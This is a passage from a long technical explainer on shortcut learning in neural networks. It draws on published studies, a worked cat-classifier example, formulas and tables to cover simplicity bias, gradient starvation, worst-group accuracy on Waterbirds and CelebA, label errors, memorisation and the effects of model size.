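Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures that joined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go by. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. It examines the strongest components of what the networks learned from these pictures and finds that they generally do pick up the vehicle half, so a network can evidently represent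 a feature that has almost no influence on its answers.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference in tasks where surface texture determines the label. The networks tended to learn from a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual variations in an image) even though the many high-frequency components (fine detail) predicted the label better.

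### What an untrained network already contains

A network's preference may be visible before training begins. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They passed them through networks with random weights and tested how well a linear classifier could predict each property from the later layers. Colour was the easiest to predict, followed by shape and then texture.

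They then trained the networks on pictures in which two of these properties always indicated the same label. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order in which the properties had been easiest to read from the untrained networks. (Whether classifiers trained on ordinary photographs favour texture over shape is a separate dispute.) Training sometimes partly suppressed the less favoured property, making it harder to read than it had been in the untrained network.

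A further experiment used strings of zeros and ones. The easy feature was linear, while the hard one followed the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input alone reveals the answer. Although the hard feature predicted the correct label 90 percent of the time, the network relied more on the easy feature once the easy feature did so 80 percent of the time.

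### Gradient starvation

These experiments show which feature a network comes to rely on, and gradient starvation offers a possible reason why it does not rely as much on the other feature later in training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where common features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for networks trained with log-loss.

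Each weight update is proportional to the error $y-p$, so once an easy feature has made $p$ nearly correct, the other weights barely change.

For the machine with a microphone and a camera, we assume for simplicity that the meow and the look are both perfectly reliable. The meow has the value 3 for a cat and −3 for any other animal, and the look has the value 1 or −1. Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 1. The table compares a model that has both features with one that has only the look. "Push" is the amount the next step will add to the look's weight.

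| Steps taken | Look only: weight | Look only: push | With meow: weight of look | With meow: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.004 |

After one training step, the model with both features already gives every cat in the training set a probability of 0.993, so there is almost no error left to correct. After ten steps, it gives a mute cat a 1 percent chance of being a cat, while the model trained only on appearance gives the same animal 91 percent.

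This example uses a linear model, although Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models. The results differ because their features predicted the label imperfectly, and training uses the resulting errors to balance a linear model's weights. When both features predict the label perfectly, no error remains to correct the balance.

Exceptions have the same effect in the original group of 10,000 animals. Once the meow model's probabilities have settled at 0.99 and 0.02, the total push on a perfectly reliable look feature is about 6 percent of its initial value. Half of that comes from the 150 exceptions.

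Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by how the finished model responds to each feature. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the training data and $z_2^*$ the trained model's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0$$

which means that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked, in a very wide network with two categories. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem cannot show which of them is responsible.

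Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two curved clusters of points on a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the clusters slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not restore the curved boundary.

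The experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence that models prefer easy features. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 percent of the training pictures, while the digit's shape matched it in only 75 percent because some labels were randomly wrong. A model trained in the standard way relied on colour, and its accuracy was only 23.7 percent when the link between colour and label was reversed. But colour was also the more predictive feature in training, which alone could explain why the model relied on it.

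Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network that learns to follow the arrows has no errors left to learn chess from. But gradient starvation can be useful if the easy feature stays reliable, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

A preference for easily extracted features can arise without log-loss, since Hermann and colleagues trained their networks with squared error. Log-loss also favors large margins, which affects how a network treats the exceptions.

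### When the harder feature is learned after all

Much of this theory treats a network as a linear function of its parameters. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop this simplification in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They study a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent on log-loss. The correct label follows the XOR rule, and a linear shortcut matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

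One theoretical analysis proves that when the data contain both a shortcut and an XOR feature, training has two main phases. At first, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR feature can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut has a much larger head start. Once the shortcut classifies most examples with confidence, the small remaining errors suppress the growth of the XOR feature. If exceptions, where the shortcut points to the wrong label, are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100 percent on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions. This happens even with enough training to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

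With a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation instead of a full proof. In the simulations, the network eventually learned XOR if the exceptions were common enough. It did not forget the shortcut, which remained in a separate group of units. In the simplified calculation, the XOR feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\right)$$

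If 1.5 percent of examples are exceptions, as in the meow table, the rate is about 0.12. At 10 percent it is about 0.40, more than three times as high.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how the amount of data affects the choice. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $p$ has a one-time cost $L(p)$ for describing the rule itself, plus a cost for its errors on each of the $N$ examples:

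$$\text{total cost} = L(p) + N \times \text{average excess cost per example}$$

A simple rule gives the shorter total description when the number of examples, $N$, is small. As $N$ grows, the bits needed to correct the simple rule's errors add up, until a more complicated but more accurate rule gives a shorter total. In the group of 10,000 animals, the meow rule needs about 0.11 bits more per animal than a perfect rule based on looks. If the rule based on looks took 10,000 more bits to describe, it would start to give the shorter total at about 90,000 animals.

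Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with two added clues, a colour and a small watermark. They estimated the complexity of each rule by training networks on data in which only one clue was informative, then predicted how much data a network would need before switching from one clue to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments.

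More data does not always help, though. It moved networks from relying on colour to relying on shape, but where the watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, adding even more data made the networks rely on the watermarks. The watermarks were complicated to learn and would be unreliable elsewhere. The theory also assumes that each rule uses only one feature, but the real networks shifted gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point.

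The preference also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) uses the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, and replaces ReLU with learned activation functions. These functions could make a network rely on either half of the picture, so gradient descent alone does not cause the preference for the simpler half. With long enough training, however, the networks came to rely mainly on the simple features.

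### Is "simple" defined after the fact?

A sceptic could say these explanations are circular. Researchers see that a network used the background, call the background simple, and then explain its use by a preference for simplicity. Unless researchers can measure simplicity before they see which features the network uses, no result could count against the theory. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the field also has no general, rigorous definition of a feature, which is why researchers so often demonstrate the bias on partly artificial pictures.

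Hermann and colleagues' wording can be criticised in the same way. They introduce availability as whatever makes a model use a feature "more so than a purely statistical account would predict". Taken alone, this only names the part of the behaviour that predictivity doesn't explain.

Their experiments are a better answer to the objection than their definition is. They set the amplification, the nesting and the size of the circle before training, and varied these while keeping predictivity fixed. The networks could have ignored the changes, and the linear ones nearly did. Hermann and Lampinen also ran their test on untrained networks, before the result it predicts. Marty and colleagues measured how hard each feature was to extract separately from which feature the networks preferred.

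These measures of how easy a feature is to extract cover several properties that often occur together, and a theory based on one property can miss the effect of another. For example, without nesting, both features in Hermann and colleagues' artificial data are linear, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' count of straight pieces, but amplification still determined which one the networks used.

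The answer is also less complete for photographs. Covering the background with noise makes it harder to extract, but may also make it less predictive by destroying information about whether the scene is land or water. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate availability from predictivity. Its measure of availability rises when the shortcut agrees with the label more often. In pictures with several shortcuts, the measure also misses one that the network learns later than the others.

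The engineers could run a fairly clean test of availability on the machine with a microphone and a camera. They would turn down the microphone, keeping every meow audible, and retrain the machine on the same animals. The meow would still predict the correct label for 98.5 percent of them. If the new machine relied more on the photographs, the change would be due to availability. If it relied on the meow as much as before, loudness was not the reason it used the meow, and the engineers could next test how complicated the look of a cat is to extract.

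## Why rare exceptions barely lower measured accuracy

The preference for easy features matters more because ordinary testing does not expose it. Average accuracy, the usual measure, hardly drops even when a classifier gets every example in a small group wrong.

The meow rule misclassifies the 100 mute cats and the 50 impostors, so its average accuracy on the 10,000 animals is 98.5 percent. Suppose the engineers also train a rule based on looks that is 98.0 percent accurate on animals of every kind, including mute cats. It makes 200 errors, 50 more than the meow rule, so it would rank lower on average accuracy. Yet it recognises 98 of the 100 mute cats, while the meow rule recognises none.

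Average accuracy is a weighted sum over groups:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\text{Acc}_g$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the share of test examples in group $g$, and $\text{Acc}_g$ is the model's accuracy on that group. Mute cats make up 1 percent of the animals, so errors on them can lower a rule's average accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### What a random test can show

A random test of 1,000 animals contains about 10 mute cats and 5 impostors. The score also depends on which animals the test happens to include. For a true accuracy $a$ and $n$ test examples, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

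$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.985 \times 0.015}{1000}} \approx 0.004$$

or about 0.4 points. About 95 percent of such tests would give the meow rule a score between 97.7 and 99.3 percent, so its half-point lead over the looks rule is close to the noise. If the two rules make unrelated errors on the same 1,000 animals, the looks rule comes out ahead in roughly one test in six.

A larger test of the same kind would make the problem worse. With 100,000 animals, the meow rule would score higher almost every time, because it really is more accurate on this population.

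Scoring ten mute cats separately is enough to reveal the fault. The meow rule gets all ten wrong, whereas a rule that recognised half of all mute cats would do so only once in 1,024 such tests. Ten cats are too few for a precise estimate, though. Even if the looks rule recognised all ten, its true accuracy on mute cats could be as low as about 70 percent.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Test sets also contain wrong labels, often more of them than exceptions. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 50,000 validation images on which researchers usually report accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all of these images and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports 11.1 percent using the same relabelling without the uncertain cases, and 15.7 percent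 using an older relabelling. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimated 6 percent, then nearer 20 percent after an expert review.

If 111 of the 1,000 animals in the test (11.1 percent) were mislabeled at random, the wrong labels would far outnumber the 15 exceptions. The meow rule would score 87.7 percent, the looks rule 87.3 percent and a perfect rule 88.9 percent, each with a standard error of about one point. The meow rule would be marked wrong on roughly 123 animals, but it would actually be wrong on only about 13 of them.

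Telling cats from other animals is easier than sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the labels would probably be more accurate. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Guo counts a label in its test set as wrong if most people chose another category, and 0.8 percent of the images have wrong labels by that standard. Even at that rate, the cat test would have 8 wrong labels, almost as many as it has mute cats.

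Wrong labels also make it harder to find exceptions by looking through a model's errors. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images, and all 66 misclassified the same 1,892 images. Among those with a clear annotation, 61 percent had a wrong label. Only 11 percent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

Some methods for cleaning data flag examples whose labels disagree with a trained model's predictions. The meow model is confidently wrong about all 150 exceptions, so such a method would flag them. If the engineers then deleted the flagged animals as presumed labeling errors, the meow rule would score 100 percent on the remaining data.

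### Accuracy on the worst group

At the throat clinic, half of the cats are mute. Suppose that cats still make up half of the animals and that 1 percent of the others still sound like cats. If $m$ is the share of cats that are mute, the meow rule's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.99) = 0.995 - 0.5\,m$$

With $m$ at 2 percent, this gives the meow rule its original accuracy of 98.5 percent, and with $m$ at 50 percent it gives 74.5 percent. The looks rule stays at 98.0 percent, so it is more accurate when more than 3 percent of cats are mute. The meow rule won the original comparison, but one percentage point more mute cats would have produced a tie.

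Worst-group accuracy is a measure that does not depend on how common each group is. The designers divide the test examples into groups, usually one for each combination of the label and the suspected spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{Acc}_g = \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{examples in group } g}$$

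| | Share of the 10,000 | Meow rule | Looks rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats that meow | 49% | 100% | 98% |
| Mute cats | 1% | 0% | 98% |
| Other animals, no meow | 49.5% | 100% | 98% |
| Other animals that sound like cats | 0.5% | 0% | 98% |
| Average accuracy | | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Average accuracy with half the cats mute | | 74.5% | 98.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 98.0% |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the corresponding quantity for the loss, $\max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\text{loss}]$, the highest expected loss in any group. They derive it by finding the mixture of groups on which the model's expected loss is highest. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

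Average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy if only the proportions of the groups change. It can fall below that if the examples within a group also change, for instance because a clinic uses a different microphone.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues measured this gap in real networks using two collections of pictures, which have since become standard tests for shortcuts.

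The Waterbirds dataset, which Hermann and colleagues later used, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The original photographs came with an outline of each bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. Most of the birds are landbirds, so the smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

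CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that contains a spurious correlation without any image editing. The label is whether the person's hair is blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. According to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), 44 percent of the training images show women without blond hair, 41 percent men without blond hair, 14 percent blond women and 1 percent blond men. Only about 2 percent of the men are blond, the same as the share of mute cats among cats, so the rule "a man's hair is dark" has few exceptions.

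Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on each collection in the standard way.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | Waterbirds on land | Blond men |
| Its share of the training images | 56 of 4,795 (1.2%) | 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) |
| Average accuracy in testing | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy in testing | 60.0% | 41.1% |

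If the smallest group also has the lowest accuracy, its errors lower the average by only about half a percentage point in each case. The networks labeled almost all of their training images correctly, including the exceptions, so the problem didn't show up in training accuracy either.

The Waterbirds test set has half of each kind of bird on each background, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 642 waterbirds on land there. With 642 images, an accuracy of 60 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with about 6.5 points for 56 images. To get the average, Sagawa and colleagues measured the accuracy of each group and weighted it by the group's share of the training set. The 97.3 percent is therefore an estimate of how the network would do on new pictures made like the training pictures, rather than the share of test images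 it classified correctly.

Other papers, such as *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024), give all four groups equal weight, which makes the average much more sensitive to the exceptions. For standard training on Waterbirds, *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports a mean group accuracy of 85.6 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 71.3 percent. Averages from different Waterbirds papers are comparable only if the papers use the same weights.

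The same paper varied how often the background matched the bird in training. The last column of this table, calculated from the paper's results, gives the most that exceptions could lower average accuracy on new pictures with the same mix.

| Birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy | Largest possible loss from exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4% | 4.7 points |
| 90% | 76.4% | 2.4 points |
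| 95% | 71.3% | 1.4 points |
| 99% | 48.7% | 0.5 points |

As exceptions became rarer, the networks did worse on them, but the effect on average accuracy still shrank because there were so few.

Choosing a model by its average accuracy can therefore mean choosing one that does worse on the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated standard training on CelebA with a much stronger penalty on large weights, average accuracy rose from 94.8 to 95.8 percent, while worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1 to 37.8 percent. A network they trained to do well on its worst group reached 88.3 percent on that group, but it would not have been chosen by average accuracy, which was only 91.8 percent.

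Some of the failure on Waterbirds may come from wrong labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) traces some of these to the script that builds the dataset, which labels a bird by searching its species name for the names of waterbirds. The script finds "tern", a seabird, in "Western", so it labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) also has the Eastern Towhee as a waterbird. A classifier that correctly recognised a Western Meadowlark on land as a landbird would be marked wrong, which would lower its accuracy on the worst group.

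In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) corrected such labels and removed pictures whose background already contained another bird. Their standard training run then reached 80.8 percent on the worst group, compared with the 60.0 percent published by Sagawa and colleagues. They trained the network differently from Sagawa's team, so the corrections may not explain the whole improvement. Average accuracy in their run was 94.0 percent, still 13 points above the worst group. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) also reports a large gap, with 97.3 percent for landbirds on land and 56.5 percent for waterbirds on land.

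### Do rare errors deserve more weight?

An engineer might answer that rare errors deserve the little weight they get. If the mix of animals stays the same and every error is equally serious, the looks rule is worse, because it makes 50 more errors per 10,000 animals than the meow rule. Ignoring the meow also gives up the accuracy gained by combining two imperfect clues, which Alavi describes as the in-distribution loss that comes with robustness.

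This argument is correct under its assumptions, but they often fail. The mix of animals may change, as it does at the clinic.

Errors on exceptions may also cost more. The meow rule misses 100 mute cats and makes 50 other errors, while the looks rule misses 2 mute cats and makes 198 other errors. If missing a mute cat costs $c$ times as much as any other error, the two rules cost the same when

$$100c + 50 = 2c + 198$$

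which gives a $c$ of about 1.5. If a missed mute cat is a sick animal that goes untreated, its cost could easily exceed that.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube visible in the X-ray, and 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore did worse on untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones and most need a diagnosis.

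Shortcut errors also tend to happen together. If the looks rule's errors are independent from one photograph to the next, using the majority answer from three photographs of an animal would cut the rule's error rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. Repeating the meow test doesn't help with a mute cat, because the rule gives the same wrong answer each time the cat is startled. If a throat infection silenced every cat in a shelter, the meow rule would miss all of them on the same day.

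The engineer's answer is right when the mix of ordinary cases and exceptions is stable, errors on exceptions do no more harm than other errors, and errors do no extra harm by occurring together. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give an example of a weak subgroup that probably matters little. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, a network's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They consider this unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

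Designers can also choose a measure between the two extremes. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, object that worst-group accuracy ignores how a model does on all the other groups. They propose the lowest average accuracy over all mixes $q$ that are close enough to an expected mix $r$:

$$\min_{q} \sum_g q_g\,\text{Acc}_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(q, r) \le \delta$$

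$D$ measures how different two mixes are, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the designers want to allow for. The formula gives the average accuracy for the expected mix when $\delta$ is zero, and worst-group accuracy when $\delta$ is large enough. In the cat example, if engineers were sure that at most 10 percent of cats would ever be mute and that nothing else would change, they could count on the meow rule to be at least 94.5 percent accurate.

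### Someone has to name the groups

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if the groups separate the exceptions from the other examples. Suppose the engineers never think of mute cats and group the cats by coat colour. If 2 percent of the cats of each colour are mute, the meow rule scores 98 percent on every colour and 99 percent on the other animals. Its worst-group accuracy is then 98 percent, the same as the looks rule's.

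Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that a list of subgroups is limited by what its author understands, and that new treatments or diseases can make it out of date. They found the chest-drain problem when a radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Hospital records may not contain the right categories either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have about each image. Training a model to do well on the worst-performing known group has the same limitation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) explains that this training gives no direct control over a group that nobody has named.

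Naming many groups to be safe tends to reduce the lowest measured accuracy by chance alone. Suppose a model is exactly 90 percent accurate on every group and the test has 50 examples of each. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 86 percent with 4 groups and about 79 percent with 64. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) describes this effect and suggests averaging the three worst groups instead of reporting only the lowest.

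A low score on a group may also have nothing to do with a shortcut, because some groups are simply hard. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tested for this by training each model twice, once in the standard way and once with extra weight on the small groups, so that relying on the spurious feature paid off less. They then compared how much probability the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

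$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of a dataset's difficulty. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ was at most 37.8 percent with every training method the researchers used, but the negative $K$ suggests that spurious correlations were not the main reason it was low.

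## How training fits the exceptions without dropping the shortcut

Accuracy barely registers the mute cats, but log-loss does. The best model that uses only the meow gives each silent animal a probability of 100/5,050 of being a cat, so the loss on a mute cat is log(5,050/100), or 3.92 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). The same calculation for all 10,000 animals gives:

| | Animals | Loss per animal | Share of the average loss |
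|---|---|---|---|
| Mute cats | 100 | 3.92 | 0.039 |
| Other animals that sound like cats | 50 | 4.60 | 0.023 |
| Cats that meow | 4,900 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Other animals, no meow | 4,950 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| All | 10,000 | | 0.077 |

Mute cats are 1 percent of the animals but account for half of the remaining loss, and all the exceptions together account for four fifths of it. Changing the weight on the meow cannot lower the loss any further. To do that, the model has to use something else in the input, and what cats look like would be enough.

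A large model can fit the exceptions more easily by memorizing a detail of each one. Suppose the photograph of one mute cat shows a torn blue cushion that appears in no other picture. A weight that links the cushion to "cat" corrects this example without affecting the others. With 150 such details, one for each exception, the model can label the exceptions correctly and use the meow for the other 9,850 animals, where the meow always gives the correct label. The loss can then fall to nearly zero, which leaves almost no error to push the weights toward detecting ears and whiskers. The model will then mislabel a new mute cat, whose photograph won't contain the memorized details.

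Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of example $i$ by comparing training with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained on all examples}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

A label counts as memorised if including the example in the training set makes the model much more likely to predict that label correctly, for instance by more than 0.5 in probability. For a meowing cat the increase is about 0, because the model can learn to recognise it from the other meowing cats. For a mute cat that the model recognises only if it was in the training set, the increase is 1.

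*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) estimated a similar score for the pictures in Waterbirds. After standard training, birds on an unusual background had higher scores than birds on their usual one.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for where a 50-layer network stores the exceptions in Waterbirds. Switching off up to three of the network's channels, the units that each apply one filter across the picture, changed training accuracy by at most 2.2 points on the ordinary groups but by up to 12 points on the exceptions. Accuracy on new exceptions stayed fairly stable, which fits the idea that these channels hold details of particular training pictures.

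Memorisation explains only part of that network's failure. It labelled 48 percent of the landbirds on water correctly in training and 36 percent in testing. For waterbirds on land, the figures were 70 and 57 percent. The network had not fitted many of the exceptions, so it relied on the background even for training pictures.

### Taking away the means to memorise

Bayat and colleagues also compared training when the model could memorise examples and when it could not. Each artificial example had a core feature that identified the label, a shortcut that matched the label 90 percent of the time, and a set of random numbers unique to that example. The shortcut was five times as large as the core feature, which made it quicker to learn.

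Without the random numbers, the model learned the shortcut first, then gradually shifted to the core feature as it fitted the exceptions, and it also did well on new exceptions. With the random numbers, it kept the shortcut, used the numbers to fit the exceptions and failed on new ones. Bayat and colleagues prove the same contrast for a linear model with a vanishingly small penalty on its weights, as the number of training examples grows without limit. They conclude that a spurious correlation is harmful mainly in combination with memorisation.

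### Larger models and heavier exceptions

Engineers might try to make the exceptions count for more in training. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues did this on CelebA and Waterbirds by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. This gave all four groups in each dataset the same total weight. In CelebA, each blond man then counted about 50 times as much as each woman without blond hair.

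They also varied model size. For CelebA, they trained a 10-layer network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took features from a fixed, pretrained network, randomly combined them into 1 to 10,000 new features, and trained only a final layer on these.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Best small model, worst-group error in training | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Best small model, worst-group error in testing | 25.6% | 26.6% |
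| Large models with no training errors, worst-group error in testing | over 60% | 42.4% or more |

As the models grew, their average test error fell, but their error on the worst-performing group rose sharply. The large models were overparameterised, meaning that they had enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, so giving them extra weight in training pushes it towards features that classify them correctly. An overparameterised model can memorise the exceptions and keep using the shortcut for other images.

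The extra weight also has little effect once the model classifies every training example correctly. The model can then shrink all the losses towards zero by scaling up its own weights, and a loss multiplied by 50 is still close to zero. For a linear model without a penalty on its weights, the final classifier is the same with or without the reweighting.

Using a small model does not prevent shortcut learning under standard training. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments without giving the exceptions extra weight, worst-group error was above 50 percent on CelebA and about 44 percent on Waterbirds at every model size. When the exceptions contribute little to the training loss, a small model minimizes that loss by following the shortcut and misclassifying exceptions.

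*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that increasing model size generally does not hurt performance on the worst group under standard training. On Waterbirds, larger pretrained models did better on that group. This is compatible with the harm from size seen with reweighting, because the training objectives differ. Sagawa and colleagues' own unweighted runs also show no clear harm from size.

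### Counting what has to be memorised

Sagawa and colleagues used artificial data to find out when a large model relies on the shortcut. They generated 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy numbers indicating the label and another 100 indicating the shortcut. The shortcut matched the label in 90 percent of the examples, and its numbers were much less noisy. When they reweighted the groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, while very large models had an error of about 55 percent.

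Whether larger model size hurt accuracy on the worst group depended on two properties of the data. When ordinary examples and exceptions were equally common, large models beat all the small ones on that group. Size also stopped hurting when the shortcut feature was noisy enough relative to the core feature. In a check that replaced the shortcut with pure noise, a large model did best.

They explain this by a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. On the 10,000 animals, the meow rule makes 150 errors and the looks rule from the accuracy comparison makes 200. A model that has to label every training animal correctly can follow the meow and memorise 150 animals, or follow looks and memorise 200. The difference grows when exceptions to the meow rule are rarer or when looks are a less reliable guide.

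In a linear version of the problem, the researchers measure the cost of memorisation by the squared size of the weights, $\|w\|^2$. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\text{min}}$ the number of exceptions and $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise available for memorising. For positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$, some classifier that uses the shortcut and not the core feature satisfies

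$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le a + \frac{b\,n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2}$$

while every classifier that fits the data using the core feature and not the shortcut satisfies

$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

The weight norm needed to fit the training data grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, but with the size of the whole training set if it uses the noisy core feature. The theorem built on these bounds gives large models a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but it applies only when at most about one example in 2,000 is an exception. It therefore supports the mechanism more than it predicts the error rates on Waterbirds.

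The same count explains why throwing data away can work better than reweighting it. Suppose the engineers keep only 50 animals from each of the four groups, because there are only 50 impostors. The meow rule is now wrong on 100 of the 200 remaining animals and the looks rule on about four, so following the looks requires far less memorisation. With reweighting, the choice is still between memorising 150 animals and memorising 200.

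Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping 3.4 percent of the training images. A large network trained on those images had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best small network trained on everything with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1 and 11.3 percent. On Waterbirds, the method keeps 56 images per group, or 224 of 4,795, and larger models also did better there, both on the worst group and on average.

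Discarding data raises average error, which was only 4.6 percent for the largest network trained in the standard way on all of CelebA. A strong penalty on large weights can also stop a model from fitting all its training data. In large models trained with reweighting, the penalty reduced worst-group error but again raised average error. With standard training, worst-group error remained high despite the penalty.

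### A perfect feature in plain view

In Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data, the core feature is noisy, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Puli and colleagues removed this excuse by including a feature that gives the label away completely:

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 and appears in the input unscaled. The shortcut $z$ equals the label in 90 percent of training examples and its opposite in the rest. Multiplying the shortcut by $B = 10$ makes it larger and therefore more available. The remaining inputs, $\delta$, are random numbers drawn separately for each example.

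Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. A model that used only the second input would have labelled every example correctly, both in training and on any new data. The trained model labelled all the training examples correctly, but scored under 40 percent on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time. It was right on about 90 percent of the new examples where the shortcut pointed to the correct label and about 30 percent of the others. It still did worse than guessing on the new data after 50,000 passes through the training data, when its training loss was around one billionth.

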